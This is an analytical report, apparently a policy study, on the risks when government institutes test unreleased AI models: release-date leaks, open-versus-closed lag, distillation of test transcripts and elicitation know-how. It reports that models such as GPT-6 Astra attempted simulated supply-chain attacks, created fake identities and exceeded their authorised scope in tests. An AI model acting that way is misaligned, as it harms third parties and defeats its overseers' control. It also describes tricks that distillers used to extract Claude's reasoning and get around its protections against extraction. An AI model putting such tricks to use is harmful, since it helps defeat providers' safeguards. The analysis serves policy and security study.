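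AISI had tested Astra before its release, so the British government probably knew at least part of this by 3 September. The public could also have learned some of it from the system card. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* points out that the card described independent evaluations in which Astra attempted simulated attacks of this kind and created fake identities, but that OpenAI's launch announcement left them out. AISI published its own account 25 days after the launch.

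AISI's finding was valuable to a government because OpenAI's tests had suggested the opposite. The company reported that GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time and Astra 0%, according to Socket. Both results can be right because the tests differed, but a government that relied on the announcement would have thought Astra was simply better behaved. A rival state could use AISI's finding as a warning against letting a similar model work unsupervised, but the finding would not help it build one.

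In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, Irregular, another outside tester, describes tasks on current commercial software and hardware with no planted flaws. Astra solved 63% of the easy tasks, compared with 14% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a large jump between two models from the same company, but here too the scores don't show whether new data, longer training or something else caused it. OpenAI calls its own results and those of its outside testers a lower bound on what the model can do, because better prompts, fine-tuning or longer runs might bring out more.

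### Release dates

When a developer asks an institute to test a model, the institute learns that the model exists and that a launch is likely. In October 2024, AISI acknowledged in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* that its staff hold commercially sensitive information. It assigned a code name to each main AI company and each pre-release test, and shared information only with named groups of staff on a need-to-know basis. It also wanted to report its findings to the developer before launch, which would be hard to do without some idea of the launch date.

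The tester knows the developer's plan, but that plan may change. OpenAI slowed Astra's release in August to expand its safety testing, and the US government had delayed GPT-5.6 earlier in the year. The model may change too. AISI considered doing most of its tests on "proxy" models, which are available earlier and similar enough to the final model, but said that nobody had settled how similar they must be.

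A competitor that learned a model's release date early could move its own launch, and an investor could trade shares in the developer or its suppliers. A customer might put off signing a contract, because what businesses can buy is "a step behind what the labs know their models can do", as Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra* puts it. The commercial risk is plausible, but nobody appears to have published an estimate of what a release date is worth, or documented a case in which a government tester leaked one.

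### How a head start compares with a rival's lag

A week's notice matters more to a rival one month behind than to one a year behind. The best available estimates of the lag compare open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, with closed ones. Many of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, so these estimates also give a rough idea of how far Chinese developers trail American ones.

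In May 2026 Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated that the best open-weight models lagged the leading models by an average of four months. It used an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, it took the best open-weight model available and found the last date on which the leading model of any kind was not significantly better. It then averaged the time between the two dates.

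The result depends on what counts as catching up. Benchmark scores are uncertain, so Epoch AI recalculated the index many times on resampled data and used a lenient rule that counted an open model as level if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the recalculations. If the open model's best estimate had to be strictly higher, the lag would be six months. Epoch AI suspects that its figure is too low, because open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, which have unpublished questions, and because the leading closed developers don't always release their best models. *How far behind are open models* suggests that public benchmarks may understate the lag by almost a factor of two. It also says that private tests could exaggerate the lag, because testers often run open models through outside hosting companies, where the models may perform worse.

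AISI found that two Chinese models lagged by four to seven months in hacking. On short tasks, GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched Claude Opus 4.6 from February, while DeepSeek V4-Pro matched a model released five months before it. On the longer cyber ranges, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI treats the range results as weaker evidence because it has few ranges. It had measured a lag of six to ten months through most of 2025, which suggests the gap was closing. But on 16 October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the newer GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind on Epoch's own cyber index. The two organisations use different tests, so the trend is uncertain.

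American testers agree about the direction. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 "significantly less capable" at hacking than the strongest closed US models. In July UK AISI / CAISI (2026) reached a similar verdict on Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. (The joint assessment came out a month after the US administration had reportedly stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments, so that ban evidently had exceptions.)

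Seven days' notice covers about 6% of the four-month lag (about 122 days), and thirty days' notice covers about 25%. Thirty days is the longest period that Executive Order 14409 gives the US government before a model goes to other trusted partners.

| Estimated lag | One week's notice | Thirty days' notice |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months (Epoch AI, general ability; AISI, cyber, lower figure) | 6% | 25% |
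| 6 months (Epoch AI, stricter rule) | 4% | 16% |
| 7 months (AISI, cyber, upper figure) | 3% | 14% |

These percentages compare two lengths of time. They would equal the share of its lead that a developer loses only if a rival could turn every day of notice into a day of progress. The loss is probably much smaller if the rival learns only the scores, because scores give its engineers nothing to train on or copy.

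The division also leaves out model outputs, elicitation methods and lasting weaknesses in the safeguards, which an evaluator might learn about and which could help a rival long after the launch. Open-weight models also don't represent all the models available in a country. Alibaba, for example, sells access to Qwen3-Max without publishing its weights, and a rival government may know of stronger models that its own companies have not released. Finally, a lag measured on past models may not hold for the next ones. AISI warns that its results don't predict whether open models will match the larger jumps made by Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in April.

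### Restricted and shelved models

The calculation above needs a launch date, which some models never get. Anthropic backed its restricted release of Mythos Preview with an initiative worth more than $100 million to secure critical software, according to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). Outsiders could read AISI's scores in April but couldn't run the model to check them or investigate new questions. AISI used its access to take a second measurement in May.

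Another developer may end this kind of head start. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April, 16 days after Anthropic's announcement. GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 2 of 10 attempts and averaged 71.4% on AISI's expert-level tasks, against 68.6% for Mythos Preview, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. AISI had earlier given Mythos Preview 73%, so a difference of three points means little. Within weeks, outsiders could buy a model of about the same ability, although its safeguards limited what they could do with it. Epoch AI reports that sceptics used the comparison to argue that Anthropic had exaggerated the danger of Mythos Preview. An institute that has tested both models can judge that claim without relying on either company's publicity.

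A government evaluator may test a model that is never released. In September 2026, OpenAI dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). If a government institute had already tested such a model, it would know how far the developer had got and why it stopped, and the public might never see the results.

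A rival state could find a shelved model's scores more useful than a month's notice of an ordinary launch. Public estimates of how far the rival lags are based on released models. It might learn from the scores that it is further behind than those estimates suggest, and might respond by spending more on its own developers. The scores also lose value, though, once the developer or a competitor releases a better model.

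### Whether knowing that something is possible helps followers

Some people argue that a rival benefits just from learning that a result is achievable. Research is expensive partly because teams can't tell a hard problem from an impossible one. Once somebody has succeeded, others can commit money and staff with less fear that the problem can't be solved. If this is right, a score could speed up a rival even though it contains no instructions.

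The first reasoning models are the natural test case for how far open models lag behind closed ones. OpenAI released o1-preview, which works through a long chain of thought before answering, in September 2024. Four months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, the first really capable open reasoning model. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* compares this with an earlier case, in which Meta's open model Llama-3-405B took more than a year to match GPT-4 on WeirdML, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning tasks.

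Four months is fast, and it fits the idea that OpenAI's success encouraged others. But R1 had not fully caught up, and DeepSeek may have been working on reasoning before it heard of o1-preview. Its engineers also had much more to go on than the knowledge that OpenAI had succeeded. OpenAI had publicly named the general method, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), and anyone could use o1-preview and study its answers. Nobody can separate the effect of knowing that reasoning models worked from that of these other clues, and two cases are too few to establish a pattern.

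Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 suggest that developers can reach similar results without first learning from a competitor that those results are possible. GPT-5.5 followed sixteen days after Anthropic made its results public, which is far too short a time to build a frontier model, so OpenAI must have done most of the work before then. Leading developers pursue many of the same goals, so news that a goal is reachable may change little for them. A developer that is further behind and has a tighter budget might gain more from it.

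Those who think the risk is small can also argue that developers announce their successes anyway. According to AISI's records, the British and American institutes published their joint evaluation of the full o1 model on 18 December 2024, three months after o1-preview had publicly demonstrated the idea. If a tester had leaked the news a month before the September launch, competitors could have started at most a month sooner. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview even though it was not offering the model to the public, and OpenAI spoke about Astra's hacking ability almost four weeks before release.

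This reply is persuasive for most launches, but weaker for a model the developer keeps secret or results it would rather not advertise. A rival may also doubt a developer's claims, because the developer has a commercial interest in making them impressive. The rival would find its own evaluator's measurements easier to believe, and they could settle a domestic argument about whether to pay for a similar project. No case of this happening with a pre-release test is documented, but being wrong would matter more for a secret breakthrough than for a product that everyone will see next month.

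### Early warning for defenders

Governments want early scores mainly so that they can prepare. AISI describes the lag between closed and open models as time for defenders to prepare before similar hacking ability becomes available in models whose safeguards anyone can remove. It estimates this lag at four to seven months. After testing Mythos Preview, AISI advised organisations to install security updates regularly, control access, configure their systems securely and keep thorough logs.

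Advice like this requires only the scores, which are enough for a government to judge that weak networks are in more danger than before and to decide how urgently to act. Somebody has to run the model on real software to find out which networks are weak, and where, and then report the flaws to the people who can fix them. That takes continued access to the model and cooperation from software makers, which Anthropic tried to arrange by giving Mythos Preview to partners.

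A few weeks' notice can matter a great deal in software security. In open-source software, the code for a security fix often becomes public before users receive the update, and an attacker can study the fix to find the flaw. On 29 October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned such fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. A software maker that knows a model with this skill is coming can shorten the delay between publishing a fix and delivering it.

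A rival state's institute could use the same warning to protect its own country's hospitals and power grid. The developer's government might accept that, since attacks on badly defended networks can spread across borders. But the same scores could also help an attacker. An intelligence service that learned a month early what a model could do would know which of its targets were about to become harder to break into, and might attack them before then.

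## Whether test outputs can train a rival's model

A rival developer can't train a model on another model's test scores, but it might be able to train one on the answers behind them. Training one model on another's outputs is called distillation. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) explains that AI companies routinely distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. A competitor can do the same with another company's model if it can collect suitable answers. An evaluator that keeps its transcripts has thousands of answers from an unreleased model, and a rival state's evaluator could hand them to a developer in its own country.

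### How distillation works

Suppose a developer wants its model to fix software bugs more reliably. It would take four steps.

1. Choose prompts. The developer collects thousands of broken programs, preferably ones that its own model can't yet repair, and writes instructions to go with them.
2. Collect answers. A script sends each prompt to the teacher, often several times, and saves the replies.
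3. Filter the answers. The developer throws out refusals, duplicates and mistakes. With software, it can run each repaired program to see whether it works. With an essay, it may need another model to give a grade.
4. Train the student. The student reads each prompt and predicts the teacher's answer one token at a time. Training adjusts the student's weights so that it becomes more likely to produce the teacher's next token.

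To score a model, an evaluator does most of the first three steps. It writes tasks, collects several attempts at each and marks them, often automatically. But it chooses the tasks to find out whether the model is dangerous, and a developer training a student model would usually choose different ones. Anthropic's example of a distiller's prompt is an instruction for Claude to act as an expert data analyst and show its complete reasoning. One such request looks harmless. According to Anthropic, the sign of distillation is variations of that request arriving tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts.

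A teacher can also help with reinforcement learning, by writing the tasks or grading the student's attempts. Anthropic says DeepSeek used Claude as a grader. In February 2026, OpenAI told a US House committee that Chinese developers had moved beyond collecting chains of thought and were now combining synthetic data, large-scale data cleaning and training on preferences, according to Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*.

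Test transcripts would supply only part of what is needed to train a rival's model. The evaluator's own tasks and automatic graders might supply more, but it has those even without access to an unreleased model.

### Training on text and on token probabilities

At each point in an answer, a model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary and then picks one. Someone who has all of these probabilities learns more from each answer than someone who saves only the text, because the probabilities also show how likely the alternatives were.

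For example, a model that has written "Take the tablets with" might continue with "food", "water" or "milk". (A real vocabulary has many thousands of tokens.)

| Next token | Teacher's probability, p | Student's probability, q |
|---|---|---|
| food | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| water | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| milk | 0.1 | 0.2 |

If the developer has only text and the teacher picked "food", the loss is

−ln q(food) = −ln 0.5 ≈ 0.693

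This loss reaches zero only when the student gives "food" a probability of 1. The example therefore pushes the student towards complete certainty, although the teacher wasn't certain. With full probabilities, the loss counts every token and weights it by the teacher's probability:

L = −Σ p × ln q = 0.7 × 0.693 + 0.2 × 1.204 + 0.1 × 1.609 ≈ 0.887

The lowest value this loss can take here is about 0.802, which the student reaches when its probabilities match the teacher's exactly.

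A student model trained on the teacher's text eventually learns the same thing as one trained on the teacher's full probabilities. Over many answers the teacher would pick "food" 70% of the time, "water" 20% and "milk" 10%, and the corrections would average out to those that the full probabilities give at once. But one answer in ten would teach the student to prefer "milk", so the student needs more examples when it learns from text alone.

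A rival may find it hard to use a model's token probabilities to train its own. The rival's model has to divide text into the same tokens as the original, or the developer has to convert the probabilities approximately. Many commercial interfaces return probabilities for only the few most likely tokens, or none at all. Evaluators who get more usually want them for steadier measurements, a benefit that Charnock and colleagues mention. The probabilities can also reveal something about a model's design.

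### Why raw chain of thought is worth more

If a student model sees only the answer to a maths problem, such as 204, it has three digits to imitate and no indication of how to reach them. The teacher model's raw chain of thought may run to thousands of tokens, including failed attempts, corrections and checks. A student that learns to predict those tokens learns a way of working that it can apply to other problems.

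The companies that Anthropic accuses of distilling Claude went to considerable trouble to get its written reasoning. Anthropic says DeepSeek's prompts asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step. *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (Infobae, 2026) describes other methods used in later campaigns. Alibaba added a fixed instruction to every request that forced Claude to set out its reasoning before answering. Moonshot AI replayed material from one session in another to get around protections against extraction. Zhipu, known outside China as Z.ai, extracted reasoning and then cleaned it for use in its GLM models.

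An evaluator with access to the raw chain of thought would not need these tricks. It might also get better training material, because an explanation the model writes afterward can leave out the false starts and checks that a student model would learn from.

Published definitions differ on which level of access includes a model's chain of thought. Charnock and colleagues allow for it under black-box access. Hurel and colleagues put it one level higher, alongside logits, and leave only the final output and refusal patterns at the lowest level. A developer that agreed to "black-box access" could therefore unintentionally give away some of the most useful training text it has, unless the agreement names the chain of thought.

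### How much data has been enough

A thousand examples can be enough to teach a narrow skill. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) started with about 59,000 questions, mostly on maths and science, and picked 1,000 for difficulty, variety and quality. They collected a reasoning trace for each from one of Google's Gemini models, then trained an open model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, on the questions and traces. The training took 26 minutes on 16 high-end chips. The model's score on a 2024 mathematics competition rose from 8 correct answers out of 30 to 15.

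When the group trained the model on all 59,000 examples instead, it answered 16 questions correctly, only one more than before. With 1,000 examples picked at random, it answered 11. A 30-question test is too small for precise comparisons, but careful selection appears to have made most of the 59,000 examples unnecessary.

DeepSeek used far more data when it distilled its own reasoning model. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes training student models with 1.5 billion to 70 billion weights on about 800,000 samples, roughly 600,000 of which involved reasoning. A student with 32 billion weights scored 72.6% on the same competition. A model of that size trained with large-scale reinforcement learning and no teacher scored 47%. For a smaller model, copying a good teacher worked better than learning by trial and error and needed much less computation.

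Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) had earlier reached a more sceptical conclusion in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*. They trained open models with up to 13 billion weights on ChatGPT's answers. Human raters judged these models about as good as ChatGPT, but more careful tests showed that they had copied its confident style while closing little or none of the gap with ChatGPT on tasks the training data didn't cover well.

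These findings are compatible because the students and their training differed. The 2023 students were weak models trained to imitate a general assistant from its final answers. The later students started from much stronger base models and were trained on full reasoning in subjects where a program can check the answers. Distillation seems to work well when the student already has most of the knowledge and needs to learn how to apply it, but it is a poor way to teach broad knowledge the student lacks. A rival developer with strong models would therefore gain more from a small set of test outputs than one with weak models.

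### The alleged campaigns

In January 2025, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of distilling its models, and a year later it told the House committee in its letter that DeepSeek was trying to "free-ride" on American laboratories. Anthropic has published the most detailed numbers. On 23 February 2026, it accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of having more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. On 10 September, it made similar accusations against seven Chinese laboratories, including Xiaomi and SenseTime, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) and Infobae.

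| Company | Anthropic's count, February 2026 | Anthropic's count, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Not accused | Over 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million, May to July |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million in 14 days of July |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Accused again |
| Zhipu | Not accused | Over 3.4 million, June and July |

In June, Anthropic had also published a figure for Alibaba of 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June. This figure can't be added to the later one because the two periods overlap.

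Some of these exchanges began as requests from a distiller's own customers. Infobae, citing Anthropic, reports that Moonshot secretly forwarded about 300,000 customer requests to Claude in ten days through 5,380 fraudulent accounts, and showed the customers Claude's answers. Real requests make good training prompts because they show what customers want, and an evaluator's test suite doesn't contain such requests.

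#### What supports the accusations

Anthropic says it linked each of the February campaigns to a company with high confidence, using internet addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, confirmation from industry partners. It says it traced some accounts to particular DeepSeek researchers and matched others to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. Outsiders can't check this because Anthropic holds the logs. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, from SCSP, an American think tank that studies technology competition with China, calls the counts allegations by the provider that nobody has independently verified. Anthropic also has an interest in the conclusion, since it supports export controls on advanced chips and argues that distillation makes those controls look less effective than they are.

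The US government backed the general accusation on 8 September. The NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. It said they had extracted "billions of tokens across millions of exchanges" from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, and judged that the Chinese government was probably aware. The agencies went further than Anthropic by calling distillation the core of these companies' development strategy.

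Some dates in the advisory are hard to reconcile. It lists Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But R1 came out in January 2025, before both GPT-5 (August 2025) and Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025). The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models, but GPT-5 and Sonnet 4.5 still came out after the period the advisory gives.

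The advisory also says that Moonshot used significant data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. But Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) mentions only one distillation case involving a Fable- or Mythos-class model, and Infobae links Fable to an attempt by Zhipu. The agencies may have had evidence that Anthropic lacked.

#### The replies

DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had not answered requests for comment when Fox News' *Top AI firm alleges Chinese labs used 24K fake accounts* appeared in February. Alibaba did not immediately respond to the September accusation, according to LBC's *Anthropic disrupted 'malicious use' of AI for cyberattacks*.

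China's commerce ministry called the American claims groundless. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), published in the state-run Global Times, reported that the ministry described distillation as a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones, and threatened countermeasures if Washington used the issue to suppress Chinese companies. ITPro's *What is AI distillation?* reported that the ministry also claimed the United States had "extensively distilled Chinese models".

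At least one American company has reportedly used other models' outputs as training data. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) cites a South China Morning Post claim that Thinking Machines used several other models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, to generate early training data for its Inkling model. But the ministry's answer mostly concerns whether distillation is acceptable, and it doesn't address Anthropic's specific claims about fake accounts and hidden origins.

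#### How much the campaigns helped

Even if every count is right, the number of exchanges doesn't show how much a student model improved. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, told Fox News that the gains were "meaningful" and "substantial" but that the company couldn't measure them precisely. He thought the distillers were mainly getting the benefit of Anthropic's reinforcement learning.

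SCSP warns against using benchmarks to answer this question, because they can't separate a Chinese developer's own engineering from what it copied. On Epoch AI's general index, the best Chinese models trailed the best American ones by roughly 26 points in September 2023 and 3 points in January 2025. The gap then widened to about 9 points by November 2025, while the distillation campaigns were supposedly under way. In a later comparison, Claude Fable 5 led Kimi K3 by five points. This uneven pattern doesn't suggest that distillation alone was closing the gap, although the gap might have been wider without it.

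The hacking results reported earlier suggest a limit on what the campaigns transferred. The agencies say Z.AI had collected billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 by mid-2026. But AISI found that Z.AI's GLM-5.2, released in June, only matched the older Claude Opus 4.6 on short hacking tasks and did worse on long ones. The new data may have come too late to train GLM-5.2, or long tasks may be harder to learn from transcripts.

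Safeguards may also have kept the campaigns from getting the most useful hacking answers. Infobae reports that Zhipu first targeted Fable's cyber capabilities, found its defences too difficult and moved to Opus 4.6. If safeguards were the obstacle, an evaluator that tests a model with its filters off would have some of the answers that the campaigns failed to get.

### How a test compares in size

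Nobody publishes how many answers a government evaluator collects, but public figures allow a rough estimate for a large test of hacking and weapons knowledge.

- **Knowledge questions.** WMDP, a public benchmark that Li, Pan and colleagues released in 2024, has 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and hacking. The estimate assumes ten answers to each, at 2,000 tokens an answer.
- **Cyber ranges.** AISI gave Mythos Preview ten attempts at a range, with up to 100 million tokens per attempt. Most of those tokens must have been the model rereading earlier steps. AISI put the cost of such a run at about $85 for Claude Opus 4.6, and at Anthropic's list price of $25 per million output tokens, $85 buys only 3.4 million of them. The estimate uses that maximum for two ranges and assumes 1,000 new tokens per step.
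- **Attacks on safeguards.** Programs can generate these in large numbers. The estimate assumes 100,000 prompts and 1,000 tokens per answer, which is a guess.

| Part of the test | Exchanges | Output tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge questions | 37,000 | 73 million |
| Cyber ranges | 68,000 | 68 million |
| Attacks on safeguards | 100,000 | 100 million |
| Total | 205,000 | 241 million |

The estimated total of 205,000 exchanges is about 1.3% of the 16 million that Anthropic reported in February and 0.14% of the 151 million it attributed to Alibaba. At Alibaba's peak rate of nearly three million exchanges a day, that many would take less than two hours. Even if the estimate is ten times too low, the test would produce less than 2% of Alibaba's total.

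But 205,000 is more than the 150,000 exchanges that Anthropic first attributed to DeepSeek. It is a quarter of the number of samples that DeepSeek used to distil R1, and 200 times the number in *s1*. An evaluation therefore produces much less data than the largest campaigns, but enough to train on.

Much of the test output would make poor training data. A multiple-choice answer on chemistry adds little, and most attacks on safeguards end in a refusal. The long hacking attempts are more useful, but in AISI's first test Mythos Preview completed a whole cyber range only three times. A rival developer could still train on the successful parts of failed attempts, and could gain more from the outputs of a model that succeeded more often.

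A dishonest evaluator could also send prompts that have nothing to do with the test. Developers look for distillation by its volume and repetition, so they would easily notice an evaluator that asked for tens of millions of answers. But 1,000 carefully chosen prompts would be less than 0.5% of the estimated total. Limits on volume can therefore stop a full-scale distillation campaign but not a collection the size of the one in *s1*. For this reason, it seems reasonable that Hurel and colleagues rate distillation through queries as a medium risk for model theft and reading the weights as a high risk.

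### What a test adds to an ordinary account

After release, a rival's developers can get a model's answers without an evaluator's help, so the question is what a pre-release test would add. The campaigns in Anthropic's September report targeted generally available models, according to Financial Express' *What is AI distillation*. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, but companies there can reach it through proxy services that resell access, one of which ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. They can also buy logs of other people's conversations from legitimate accounts, according to Tom's Hardware.

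Pre-release access offers the answers earlier, and distillers do seem to care about having the latest model. When Anthropic released a new model in the middle of MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to it within 24 hours. Training can follow quickly too. Fable 5 went on general release on 9 June 2026, and American and British testers were assessing Kimi K3 in July. If the agencies are right that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on Fable's outputs, Moonshot collected and used them within weeks. A 30-day head start could therefore bring a student model's release forward noticeably, but only if the evaluator had collected enough useful answers before the launch.

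A test also gives an evaluator text that customers may never see. Raw chain of thought is most useful for training a rival model in general reasoning. Answers from a helpful-only model with its filters off are most useful for hacking and weapons, where an ordinary account is likely to get a refusal or a weaker answer. Evaluators collect the most data on these subjects, so even a small set of transcripts could supply what millions of purchased exchanges would lack. In hacking, however, a program can check whether an attack worked, so a capable developer can train its own model by reinforcement learning on practice targets, without another model's outputs.

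Higher rate limits are a smaller advantage than they seem. On Alibaba's busiest day, more than 3,500 accounts sent nearly three million requests, an average of at most about 850 each. An evaluator might be able to send that total through one account, which would save a rival the cost and trouble of running thousands of fake ones, but the developer would know exactly who sent the requests.

The quality of the answers may matter more for training a rival's model than the quantity. The NSA, CISA and FBI advise companies to alter their responses subtly when they suspect distillation. They also suggest quietly sending suspected distillers to a weaker model, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026). A developer can't do this to an evaluator without ruining the test, which would then measure the altered model. It has to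 give a rival's evaluator genuine answers and rely on other protection, such as a contract that forbids keeping the answers for training.

All of these advantages are larger when the developer restricts a model to selected partners. Distillers with ordinary accounts couldn't query Mythos Preview after its announcement in April. They would have had to steal a partner's access, persuade somebody to pass on transcripts or wait for a model of similar ability to go on sale. A rival state's evaluator with permission to test a restricted model would have a source of training data that its country's developers couldn't buy.

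## Elicitation methods and weak points in safeguards

Even if an evaluator deleted every transcript, its staff would still remember how they got the model to perform at its best and where its safeguards failed. A rival state's developers might use the elicitation methods to get more out of their own models, and its hackers might use the weak points in the safeguards to misuse the tested model.

### Why two testers can report different scores

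In 2024, AISI listed several ways an evaluator can raise a model's score: rewording the prompt, adjusting settings such as the randomness of the answers, getting past the safeguards, building a scaffold and, where the developer allows it, fine-tuning. Results from 2026 show that the score also depends heavily on how many tokens the evaluator lets the model use.

AISI's *More compute, more capability* measures this with a time horizon, the length of task (in the time a skilled person would need) at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. On AISI's narrow hacking tasks, one recent model had a horizon of about 40 minutes with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task, and about 4 hours with a limit of 50 million. Two testers who chose those limits would get estimates for the same model that differed by a factor of six. For the most capable models, the same change raised the horizon from roughly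 2 hours to 14.

A low token limit mostly affects long tasks. AISI found that a task a person could finish in a minute takes a model thousands of tokens, while an hour-long task takes millions. The model runs out of tokens on the longest tasks first, and the tester may wrongly conclude that it lacks the skill. No model finished The Last Ones, AISI's 20-hour simulated network attack, with fewer than 30 million tokens.

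*Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, on AISI's work with Irregular, reports that the success rate rises by about the same number of percentage points each time a tester doubles the token budget. In AISI's illustration, a model succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million. A 25-fold increase is about 4.6 doublings, so each doubling would add about 5.4 points. The last doubling would add 25 million tokens, as many as the whole budget before it. It can still be worthwhile, because models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after 10 million tokens.

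The number of attempts matters too. If a model succeeds with probability p on each independent attempt, its chance of succeeding at least once in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k

Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in 3 of its first 10 attempts. If its true success rate were 30%, it would have an 83% chance of finishing at least once in five attempts (1 − 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.83). A tester could correctly report either 30% or 83%, depending on whether they count success per attempt or within five attempts. The five-attempt figure may be more relevant to an attacker who can keep trying, and the per-attempt figure to one who will be caught after a single failure.

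*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) compared these effects across subjects. The team, based mainly at AISI, ran six OpenAI and Anthropic models on five benchmarks with much larger budgets than usual. They also replaced the older part of a long session with a summary so that the model could keep working, and let the model submit another answer after each attempt. The table shows average gains in percentage points, except for the HealthBench budget gain, which is in that test's own points. The last two columns overlap, so they can't be added together.

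| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget | Gain from larger budget | Gain from repeated answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 6.4 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 17.3 |
| TerminalBench (software) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 10.4 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 14.4 |
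| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 14.2 |

The FrontierMath figures are rough because the test had only 12 problems. The gains from a larger token budget in software are small partly because testers already use large budgets there. When AISI started at 1 million tokens and increased the budget to 10 million, scores on the two software benchmarks rose by about 25%.

Letting the model answer repeatedly raised scores on every benchmark, but the size of the gain depended on what the tester told the model. On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain was 25.2 points when the tester told the model whether each answer was correct, and 9.3 points otherwise. McFadyen and colleagues counted a task as solved if any answer was correct. When they counted only the first or last answer, which is closer to ordinary use, scores fell on most benchmarks.

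A better scaffold can raise a model's score and reduce the number of tokens it needs. For AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, staff spent two weeks improving the tools, instructions and structure of a scaffold for hacking tasks. The same model's success rate rose by nearly 10 percentage points. The improved scaffold also reached a 25% success rate with about 13% of the tokens that an unoptimised one needed.

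Some evaluators get less than two weeks. In 2024 AISI described quick automated tests that took a few days and gave low confidence that evaluators had seen a model's best performance. Its standard tests, with elicitation designed for the particular model, took one to two weeks, and its most thorough tests took several weeks.

### Whether elicitation methods transfer

The simplest methods work across companies. McFadyen and colleagues used the same basic scaffold for every model, and newer models from both OpenAI and Anthropic usually did better with larger budgets. A rival developer could reasonably expect some benefit from trying the same methods on its own models.

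But they wouldn't need access to an unreleased model to learn these methods. McFadyen and colleagues have published theirs, and they ran their tests on Inspect, AISI's free open-source software. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* also lists elicitation methods, tools and resources among the details that third-party evaluations increasingly need to disclose, because nobody can interpret a score without them.

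Experimenting is cheap as well. AISI's runs with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 each on average and never more than $60. At that average, a rival making five attempts at each of 71 tasks, as many as in AISI's capture-the-flag suite, would spend about $3,550 on tokens. Designing good tasks and paying staff would cost much more.

A weaker model may also gain less from the same methods. AISI and Irregular compared older and newer models with the same type of scaffold and found that the newer ones made better use of large budgets. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from the non-profit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), estimates that a developer that uses a tenth of the computation in training needs about 25 times (10^1.4) as much in use to get the same performance. This works only up to a point, because performance eventually levels off.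 Larger models also gain more from each extra token on long, hard tasks, which are the ones a rival would most want its model to complete.

A scaffold AISI has adjusted for one model may not suit another, since some of the adjustments will correct mistakes particular to the first model. A rival's engineers could spend two weeks making similar adjustments for their own model. They would gain more if the developer had shared its own unpublished scaffold with the evaluator, which Charnock and colleagues include in "comprehensive" information.

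Elicitation knowledge is probably more useful for getting results from the tested model than for improving a rival's. If a state's hackers could buy access to the model on launch day, they could start with a scaffold that the state's evaluator had already refined. Other users might need weeks to build one as good, and would pay more for the same results in the meantime. Outside developers do catch up, though. On SWE-bench, a public software benchmark, their scaffolds raised the average success rate of the best models by almost 40% in late 2024.

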